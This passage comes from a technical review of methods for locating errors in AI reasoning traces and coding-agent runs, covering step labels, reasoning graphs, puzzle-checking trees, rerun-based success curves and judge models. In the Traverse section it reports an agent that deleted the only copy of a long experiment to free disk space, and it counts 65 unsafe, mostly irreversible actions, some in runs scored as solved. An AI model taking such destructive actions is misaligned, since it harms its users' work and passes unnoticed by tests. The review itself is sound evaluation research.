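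In reinforcement learning, it averaged 65.4% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for training on final answers alone. The whole gain came from AIME, where it scored 38.9% against 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 70.7% against 70.9%.

One result suggests that first-error labels mislead a scorer when the solver revises its work. One of the six solvers in the best-of-N test was a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a single answer from it was right 51.6% of the time. A scorer trained only on PRM800K labels chose a right answer 46.0% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. The full model chose a right answer 63.3% of the time, and a scorer that gives every step the label of the final answer did so 62.4% of the time, so most of the improvement doesn't require a model of repair.

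### How much the learned state carries forward

The update can be rewritten as

g_t = β_t + κ_t × g_{t−1}, where κ_t = 1 − α_t − β_t

The coefficient κ measures how much the score after a step depends on the score before it. In the invented numbers for trace A, κ is 0.85 at step 3 and 0.93 at step 5, so the earlier state mostly carries over at those steps. In the trained model, the median κ is 0.092, and 79% of steps have a κ between −0.2 and 0.2. At a typical step, changing the previous state from certainly invalid to certainly valid would raise the new score by only about 0.09. The model mostly scores each prefix from its text instead of carrying an error forward through the matrix.

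A high repair probability doesn't by itself show that an error was repaired. In one of Gan and colleagues' worked examples, a solver correctly counts the four-digit numbers that contain a 2 or a 3, and four of its steps have repair probabilities between 0.84 and 0.91 although there was nothing to repair. A score that climbs from low to high is a better sign of a repair.

A small κ also weakens the training signal from the final answer, which is multiplied by κ at every step it passes back through. After two typical steps, less than 1% of the signal is left. Even so, blocking it from reaching earlier steps lowered beam search performance by 6.7 points. Perhaps the minority of steps with a larger κ matter a great deal, or κ was larger early in training.

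A solver can return to a valid state without announcing that it has repaired an error. In another example, a solver looks for odd numbers whose squares are at most 161 and wrongly includes 13, whose square is 169. In the next step it works out the value that 13 leads to, finds that this value breaks a limit in the problem, and drops 13. The score falls from 0.99 to 0.43, then rises to 0.89.

In the second example, a solver simplifying 7√75/75 claims to cancel a common factor of 7, which 75 does not have, but leaves the expression unchanged. The solver never withdraws the claim or uses it. The score falls from 0.99 to 0.40, then climbs to 0.80 and eventually to almost 1. The score recovers in both examples, so a recovery doesn't show whether an error was repaired or never mattered.

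### Deleting the faulty claim

Jia and colleagues describe the state as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second was derived from the first. The graph contains an error if some node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes it was derived from.

If a solver only adds nodes, an error stays in the graph permanently. Their main method assumes that solvers only add nodes. A solver that revises its work also deletes or replaces nodes, so an error can disappear. In trace A, step 2 adds the $3 price and the $12 total, and step 3 adds the $9. Step 4 removes all three nodes and adds the $2 price and the $8 total. The graph contains an error after steps 2 and 3 but not after steps 4 and 5.

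To score such a trace, they would convert each prefix into its graph and write the graph out as plain reasoning without the retracted parts. Their scorer, trained on traces without revisions, would then estimate the probability of an error. A step that lowers the estimate has improved the solution, and a step that raises it has introduced an error or made one worse.

The paper says the scorer "could in principle be applied" in this way but reports no experiments with graphs. It does test the effect of labeling flawed traces as correct in the training data, as would happen with trace A. Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the error-free training traces with traces that contained errors and kept the label "correct". The average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 64.3 to 62.0. A modest share of mislabeled traces therefore does little harm to first-error detection, but the share may be much larger among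 traces from reasoning models.

Building the graph is the unsolved part. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that displays a trace as a network of steps and the premises they rest on. For each step that makes a checkable claim, a language model reads everything before it and lists its premises. The method comes from an earlier study, where it found 90% of the premises. A missed link could leave an error in the repaired solution when the solver retracts something. If the graph doesn't link the $12 total to the $3 price, for example, the program deletes the price but keeps the total.

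People have trouble with the same passages. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions in traces with self-corrections, branches or changes to earlier claims.

The graph definition also counts harmless errors as still in force, since the remark that 4 is prime would remain as a false node to the end. To tell whether an error matters, a program would have to limit its check to the nodes that lead to the answer.

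### Testing whether a branch can still succeed

For some puzzles, a program can build the structure and check it exactly. Li and colleagues did this in ARBOR for logic grids, the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24), and planning problems such as stacking blocks in a given order.

1. A parser, the language model Qwen3.8-27B, assigns each step one of seven operations: deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying, rejecting, committing to an answer, restating, or none of these. It also writes the content in a fixed notation, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact.
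2. An ordinary program builds a tree from these operations. A derived result goes under the node it depends on, an assumption opens a new branch, and a rejection closes a branch and everything below it.
3. Three oracles, programs written for each task, test the nodes. One checks whether a derived fact follows from the established facts and the rules. Another checks whether a correct complete solution is still reachable from a node, and the last checks whether a committed answer is correct.

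The reachability oracle checks whether a correct solution can still be reached from a node. If none can, the node is dead. The oracle compares a logic grid with its unique solution, tries the arithmetic still possible with the unused numbers in the 24 Game, and runs a planner for the planning problems.

Since a solver that reasons in text can always start again, the oracle checks only whether the current branch can be completed without undoing anything. In the pen problem, it would mark the branch with the $3 price as dead from step 2. Step 4 of trace A would open a new branch from step 1, and the answer of $6 would depend on steps 1, 4 and 5. In trace B, the answer of $9 would depend on steps 1, 2 and 3, which include the error.

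A wrong assumption made while exploring a case doesn't count as an error, even if the case leads to a dead end. In one logic grid, the solver uses a clue that keeps Bob out of house 5 to rule out a case. Four steps later, under a new assumption about Carol, it puts Bob in house 5. That placement is an error because it contradicts the clue, and the solver never catches it.

### Whether people confirm ARBOR's labels

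Li and colleagues had four researchers judge steps that ARBOR or a simpler method had flagged. The researchers saw each step in context, with a description of the alleged failure. For unsupported deductions, the category that covers most reasoning errors, they confirmed 78% of ARBOR's flags. They confirmed 9% of the flags from a public process reward model and 11% of those based on the solver's confidence in its own words.

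The comparison itself explains part of the gap. The process reward model was trained on mathematics, and the study took the lowest-scored 1% to 2% of steps in each trace whether or not their scores indicated errors. Each step also had only one reader. ARBOR's recall of 80%, against 9% for the process reward model, is weaker evidence because 35 of the 44 confirmed errors came from steps that ARBOR had flagged.

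The researchers confirmed only 32% of ARBOR's claims that a solver had abandoned a line that could still succeed, compared with 27% for a method that looks for words such as "alternatively". In 11 of these cases, they couldn't tell from the text whether the abandoned line could still succeed, even though the puzzle was small. After seeing the oracle's verdict and the chain of results behind it, they settled nine and agreed with the oracle on seven.

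### Errors that end up in the answer

Li and colleagues measured how strongly each type of failure was associated with a wrong answer, using odds ratios that control for the task and the length of the trace. A ratio of 1 means no association. Making a derivation that the established results don't permit had a ratio of 2.90, which rose to 4.57 when they compared traces of the same problem. Recording a false result for a check had a ratio of 1.70, and wrongly rejecting a workable line of reasoning had a ratio of 0.87.

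The largest ratio, 10.12, was for committing to an answer that the task or the solver's own results contradict. That figure is mostly circular, because a wrong final answer counts as an instance. Counting only answers that the solver later revised lowered the ratio to 2.11, and within the same problem it was 1.41, which is not statistically distinguishable from 1.

An error's position in the tree is much more informative than its presence. In the 24 Game, 56% of traces contained at least one unsupported derivation, but 78% ended with a correct answer, so at least a third contained such an error and still succeeded. The table shows how often these errors were among the steps that the committed answer depended on.

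| Task | Unsupported derivations that the answer rested on | Wrong answers resting on at least one | Correct answers resting on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids | 6% | 35% | 15% |
| 24 Game | 14% | 65% | 1% |
| Planning problems | 9% | 79% | 13% |

Solvers abandoned most of these errors, usually without a check having exposed them. In the logic grids, the solver never checked 59% of the unsupported derivations. Its first check passed another 36% and caught only 5%.

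An error can also return after the solver has rejected it. In 82% of 24 Game traces and 48% of logic-grid traces, the solver at some point derived something from a hypothesis it had already rejected. The rejection had usually been right, and the solver nearly always returned to the hypothesis without writing that it was doing so. This is another reason to read a trace to the end before marking an error as repaired.

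Tracking errors this way requires tasks with a finite search space and answers that a program can check. Li and colleagues exclude open-ended reasoning, mathematical proof and agents' work because nobody has defined a workable branch for them. They also tuned the parser to the Qwen3 models. On the same traces they had used to develop it, the parser assigned an acceptable operation to at least 89% of steps, but got the content exactly right in 78% to 85% of the steps that had content.

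### What each method records about a repair

The table shows what each method would record about the wrong price in trace A once the solver has corrected it.

| Method | Record after step 4 | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels | A minus at steps 2 and 3 and a plus at step 4 | Which error step 4 corrected |
| Break and repair probabilities | A score that rises from 0.13 to 0.91 | Which error the solver repaired, and whether it had mattered |
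| Reasoning graph | A solution without the $3, the $12 and the $9 | The error itself, unless the earlier graphs are kept |
| ARBOR's tree | A closed branch with the wrong price and everything derived from it, and a new branch with the right one | How likely the solver was to leave the wrong branch |

The tree is the most complete record, but the hardest to produce outside puzzles. For other traces, an annotator who follows the rule sheet already records the most useful part of the tree, the link between an error and its repair. These links also help when a solution has two errors. If a solver gets both the price and the discount wrong and then corrects only the price, the state stays invalid, so valid and invalid labels alone would not show the repair.

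## Testing labeled errors against reruns

Marking a step as the decisive mistake implies that the solver's chance of success fell there, and reruns can check this. In the short mathematical traces that Lin and colleagues studied, the last chance of success usually vanished at a different token from the one annotators marked as the error. Shen and colleagues ran a fuller check on coding agents. They restarted failed runs from many points, measured where the prefix value V fell, and compared those drops with the steps that judge models and a human reader marked as the first mistake.

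### Building a curve of V for a failed run

The main agent was mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple coding agent, running the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 with thinking mode off. Shen and colleagues ran it eight times on each of 150 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check the fix, and allowed 100 steps per run. The agent fixed 77 of the bugs every time and never fixed 28. They took failed runs only from the 21 bugs it fixed two to six times, because a run has to start with a fair chance of success before anyone can see where it lost that chance.

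To restart a run from the middle, they replayed its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. After every step they compared the output and the changed files with the original, and they dropped the run if anything differed. About a quarter of the runs failed this check, usually because a command printed random values. That left 47 failed runs, and each went through the same procedure:

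1. Sample eight continuations from the start of the run, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where two neighboring estimates differ by at least 0.25, sample steps in between to narrow down the drop.
3. Sample 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop.
4. Sample 24 continuations from steps where nothing has succeeded, to find the point of no return.
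5. Sample at least 16 continuations before and after each step that a judge marked as the first mistake.

This took about 331 continuations per run and 15,576 in total.

Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop in V the decisive step. The point of no return is the step from which they treat a run as lost, because V stays below 0.15. With 24 continuations, a step qualifies only if none of them succeeds. They also measure how concentrated the loss is:

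C = largest drop / sum of all drops

A failure is a cliff if C is at least 0.5 and an erosion otherwise. In trace B, the pen solution that never corrects the $3 price, V dropped by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, so C is 0.56 and the failure is a cliff. If the wrong price had lowered V only to 0.55, the drops would have been 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30. C would be 0.39 and the failure would be an erosion, even though the text of the trace would be the same.

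Sampling noise makes V appear to rise and fall where it is really flat, so each curve was smoothed to keep it from ever rising. The smoothing also erases genuine recoveries, and there was clear evidence of a recovery in two runs.

### Where the judges put the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced Traverse, a dataset of hand-labeled agent runs. Four OpenAI models acted as judges using the Traverse prompt, which asks for the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and that contributed to the failure. The judges also read ten successful runs without knowing that these had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human reader with a software engineering background labeled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones.

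| Reader | Failed runs with a step marked | Successful runs with a step marked | Labels on the decisive step | Tested labels with no drop in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 1 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 0 | 26 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 9 of 12 |
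| Human | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 2 | 5 of 10 |

The four main judges gave 162 labels, seven of which were on the decisive step. Another 67 came before it, 45 came after it, and 43 came after the point of no return. Because the judges often chose the same step, the 162 labels covered 95 distinct steps. V did not drop at 64 of these, dropped by less than 0.2 at 27, and dropped by 0.2 or more at only four.

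With 16 continuations on each side, "no drop" is a rough finding. A real fall from 0.40 to 0.30 would look like no drop about a third of the time, so some of the 64 steps may have caused a small drop. A fall from 0.40 to 0.10 would look like no drop only about 3% of the time, so the measurements rule out a large drop for most of the labeled steps.

Only 88 labels, or 54%, came after the decisive step. Shen and colleagues report that 81% of the labels mark symptoms of the failure, but that figure is less useful because it includes every label where V did not drop, even one placed well before the decisive step.

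The judges did better than chance. On average, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of the label for the two GPT-6 judges, compared with 14% for the human, 5% for o3 and 4% for a step chosen at random.

### How far the judges agreed with one another

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so a vote between them adds little. The closest pair of clearly different judges, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave the same answer on 21 runs and came within three steps of each other on 24. In only eight of those 21 runs did both judges mark the same step, out of 29 failed runs in which both marked one. Of the other 13, seven were successful runs and six were failed runs that both judges said contained no mistake.

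Some judges were also inconsistent. When asked three times about the same 20 runs, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times on 19 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol on 15, but GPT-5.5 did so on only six and o3 on five. A single label from GPT-5.5 or o3 is therefore partly due to chance. The GPT-6 judges' consistency doesn't make their labels right, since V didn't drop at about two-thirds of them either.

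The newest judges marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, and Shen and colleagues treat these marks as false alarms. That fits the prompt's definition, which requires an error to contribute to a failure. But some of the marked steps may have been real errors that the agent later repaired. Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful coding runs in their dataset. Shen and colleagues did not sample continuations from the successful runs, so nobody knows whether V fell at the marked steps and then rose again.

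The human reader raised only one false alarm but often marked errors late. Of the 23 steps the human marked in failed runs, 18 came after the decisive step, and ten of those 18 came after the point of no return. The study ran continuations from both before and after only ten of the 23 marked steps, and V did not drop at five of them. With so few tests, the true share of marked steps with no drop could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The ten tested steps were also not a random sample, because the study placed its continuations to find the drop and to test the judges' labels.

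### Why readers and reruns point to different steps

In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing between parts of a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib. It confirmed the bug and read the relevant class at step 5, after which nine of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the fix belonged in a different class and searched for that class's file, after which none of 32 continuations succeeded. The search was harmless, but the belief behind it caused the run to fail. Three of the four judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, o3, marked step 49, a test run that passed.

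A second run involved a proxy failure in the Requests library. At step 24 the agent decided that a security fix in Python explained the failure, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea. The success rate fell from 6 of 16 before the script to 2 of 24 after it. The GPT-6 judges marked step 24, one step before the measured drop, while GPT-5.5 and o3 marked step 35, when the agent put the idea into the code.

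V can fall as soon as the agent adopts a wrong idea, but the evidence that readers look for often appears only when the agent acts on it. Across the 47 runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through, and in 35 runs the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Edits made up 6% of decisive steps, compared with 31% of the steps the judges labeled.

This explanation doesn't cover every miss. When the loss was sudden, 29 of 53 labels came after the drop. When the loss was spread out, 46 of 109 labels came before the largest drop, often on an early step that looked like a mistake but had caused no loss. The GPT-6 judges tended to place the label too early, while o3 and GPT-5.5 tended to place it too late.

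Hand labels can still locate the damage at about the right stage of a run. Zhao and colleagues' annotators marked decisive errors at a median of step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps, which is proportionally about as early as the measured drops.

### Losses spread over many steps

Only 17 of the 47 failures were cliffs, where a single step accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, no step did, so a reader asked where the run was lost has no good answer. Some of the 30 may be cliffs, because in simulations with known answers the method mistook about a fifth of one type of cliff for erosion, where the loss is spread over several steps.

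A single error can still cause an erosion. In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the agent formed a wrong idea about which function was producing invalid numbers at step 7. It pursued that idea for the next twenty steps, while V fell gradually from about 0.75 to almost zero. An annotator following the rule sheet could mark one fatal error at step 7 and list the later steps as dependent on it. That label would correctly identify the mistake, but it would not show when the agent lost its chance to recover, which happened gradually over the later steps.

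The exact decisive step is also hard to measure. When Shen and colleagues simulated their whole procedure on the curves they had found, it picked the same step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Even a reader who always knew the right step would therefore often disagree with the measured one, so seven hits out of 162 is not as bad as it looks. The GPT-6 judges came within three steps of the decisive step in 32% of runs, which isn't far below 47%.

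Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more reliable, and they found one in all 47 runs. It came a median of two steps after the decisive step on cliffs and 13 on erosions. But a run can sometimes recover after this point. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, they put the point of no return at step 76, yet four of eight continuations from step 94 succeeded, as did all eight from step 96. The agent had apparently recovered but hit the 100-step limit before finishing. The definition requires V to stay low at every later step, which the search evidently did not ensure. A value below 0.15 also allows for an occasional recovery.

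In six runs, estimated V was 0.12 or lower before the agent took its first step, although the agent had fixed the same bug in at least two of its eight original attempts. Two of these runs had their point of no return at step 0, so they contained no fatal step.

### Restarting at a measured step or a labeled one

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the curves would help a program decide when to abandon a run and start again. They restarted at the earliest step where a fresh attempt with the remaining steps had a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than the current run, and compared this with restarting at other points. The first column covers only runs that failed. The second gives the estimated success rate over all runs of the same tasks, including those that would have succeeded without a restart.

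| When to restart | Success on failed runs | Success on any run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| First step where a restart is worth 0.10 more | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Step marked by GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Step marked by GPT-6 Astra | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Step marked by GPT-5.5 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Step marked by o3 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
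| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured step raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it. On failed runs alone, the GPT-6 labels did slightly better than the measured step, but the GPT-6 judges lost this advantage by also restarting successful runs. The study had curves only for failed runs, so it assumed that a policy based on V would never restart a run that was going to succeed. A real controller sometimes would, because a run can succeed after V has been low. The comparison shows that the judges can't tell which runs need a restart, but it doesn't show that their labels come too late to help once a run is known to be failing.

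Shen and colleagues also tested some of the restarts by launching 240 fresh attempts from the measured restart points of 30 runs. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting therefore helped, but less than predicted. Sampling hundreds of continuations to decide on one restart is impractical, so the curves are mainly useful for testing signals that take less compute.

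Having a model read a run while it is in progress takes little compute and gives some indication of whether the run can still recover. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the start of a run and decide whether the agent had already passed the last point where annotators saw a chance of recovery. When the model said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. It caught that many when given the task's main requirements, and 18.2% when given only the task's name. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before the point had passed.

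### A second agent, and what the study leaves open

Shen and colleagues repeated the study on the same 150 bugs with a weaker agent, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which succeeded in 34% of its attempts, compared with 68% for the main agent. They sampled 20,720 continuations for 60 failed runs, 40 of which were erosions. The four judges gave 217 labels, 14 of which named the decisive step. V did not drop at 63% of the labeled steps, and the GPT-6 judges marked a mistake in all ten successful runs. Restarting at the measured point gained 0.05, while restarting at the labeled step lost between 0.03 and 0.13, depending on the judge.

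The second agent's results confirm the mismatch between labels and drops. Its restart results are weaker evidence because the agent usually ran out of steps and gained little from a fresh start. Both agents come from the same model family and use the same simple framework, and all the tasks come from one benchmark of code fixes. The four main judges come from one company, and results from a single human can't show how much people vary.

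The choice of tasks may also matter. The study excluded bugs that the agent fixes almost every time. A failed run on such a bug starts with a high chance of success and loses it, so a reader might find the error more easily.

### What first-mistake labels are good for

In Traverse, Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs on code fixes, computer tasks in a terminal and biology data analysis. Two annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73, about as well as annotators in other agent studies. Under the labeling rules, a step is an error only if it takes the task off every path that could still solve it. Read literally, this would make every error unrecoverable, but the rules also allow a run to contain an error and still succeed.

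The agent solved the task in 343 runs despite a marked mistake, about 30% of the runs that had one. The share was 72% for code fixes and 19% for terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, because a failing test often exposes a coding error that the agent missed. A labeler can use these rates to estimate roughly how recoverable a first mistake is in each kind of task. The rates don't show how recoverable any particular error is, and they depend on the agents in the sample.

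Another 588 runs, about 43% of all failures, had no single decisive mistake. Shen and colleagues also found that many failures have no single decisive step, though the two studies define such failures differently. Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by marking every step that contributed to a failure.

Frontier models used as judges were poor at reproducing the hand labels. The best of six identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed coding runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. When answers within three steps of the label counted as correct, the best scores rose to about half.

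The labels did prove useful for training. Rahman and colleagues used step labels from about 1,900 runs to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter scorer, and then had it pick the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 terminal tasks, Scout's picks succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 78.0% and 75.8%. Three frontier agents working alone solved between 75.6% and 76.8% of those issues, so Scout's gain over them was small.

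Scout ranks attempts by its estimate of how likely each whole attempt is to be correct. Its success shows that step labels can train a small model to recognize a good run, but not that the marked step caused the failure. A scorer could pick good attempts even if most of its labels were several steps away from the actual error.

Readers can also notice harm that V doesn't measure. In one run in Traverse, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run passed its tests, so continuations from just after the deletion could have a high V. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some were in runs that counted as solved. An annotator who wants to label such damage has to find it by reading the run, or change the tests to detect it.

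### Editing the suspected step

Shen and colleagues let the agent continue unaided, but one can also test a label by correcting the suspected step and seeing whether the run then succeeds. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this for the multi-agent system Magentic-One. It split each failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the system made a new plan. For each attempt, GPT-4o identified a suspected faulty step and wrote a better plan or instruction to replace it. The system then ran three times from that point.

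A proposed fault counted as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. If fewer succeeded but the agents had followed the edit in at least two runs, the fault counted as partly confirmed when the runs got closer to the solution and refuted when they did not. All other cases were inconclusive.

| Task set | Proposed faults | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
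| Web tasks (AssistantBench) | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed questions (GAIA) | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Easier questions (GAIA, level 1) | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| All | 234 | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

The tests refuted almost as many faults as they confirmed, and more than half gave no clear answer. In one refuted case, GPT-4o attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, which the agent had in fact already opened. The agent opened the file again as told, and the run still failed. In one inconclusive case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues added the ability to jump to the bottom and improved how the agent read PDFs, three previously inconclusive cases succeeded.

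GPT-4o is an old model, and current judges would probably propose better faults. But the human labels also had problems. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed GAIA runs from Who&When, the hand-labeled dataset, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those runs the system made several attempts, each with its own mistake, and in seven they saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain but only 7% of the uncertain ones. A judge's low score against such labels is therefore partly due to the labels.

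A confirmed fault is limited evidence about cause. Agents behave partly at random, so if unedited reruns succeed 30% of the time, they would still pass the two-out-of-three test 22% of the time. To separate the edit's effect from luck, Ma and colleagues would have to compare edited runs with plain reruns from the same step, as Shen and colleagues' continuations do. The edit also adds information that the agent did not have. A hint to check the price of a group will probably lead the solver in trace B to $6 whether it comes before step 2 or after step 3. Because several edits can each rescue the same run, a successful edit shows that help at that step was enough, but not that the run became unrecoverable there.
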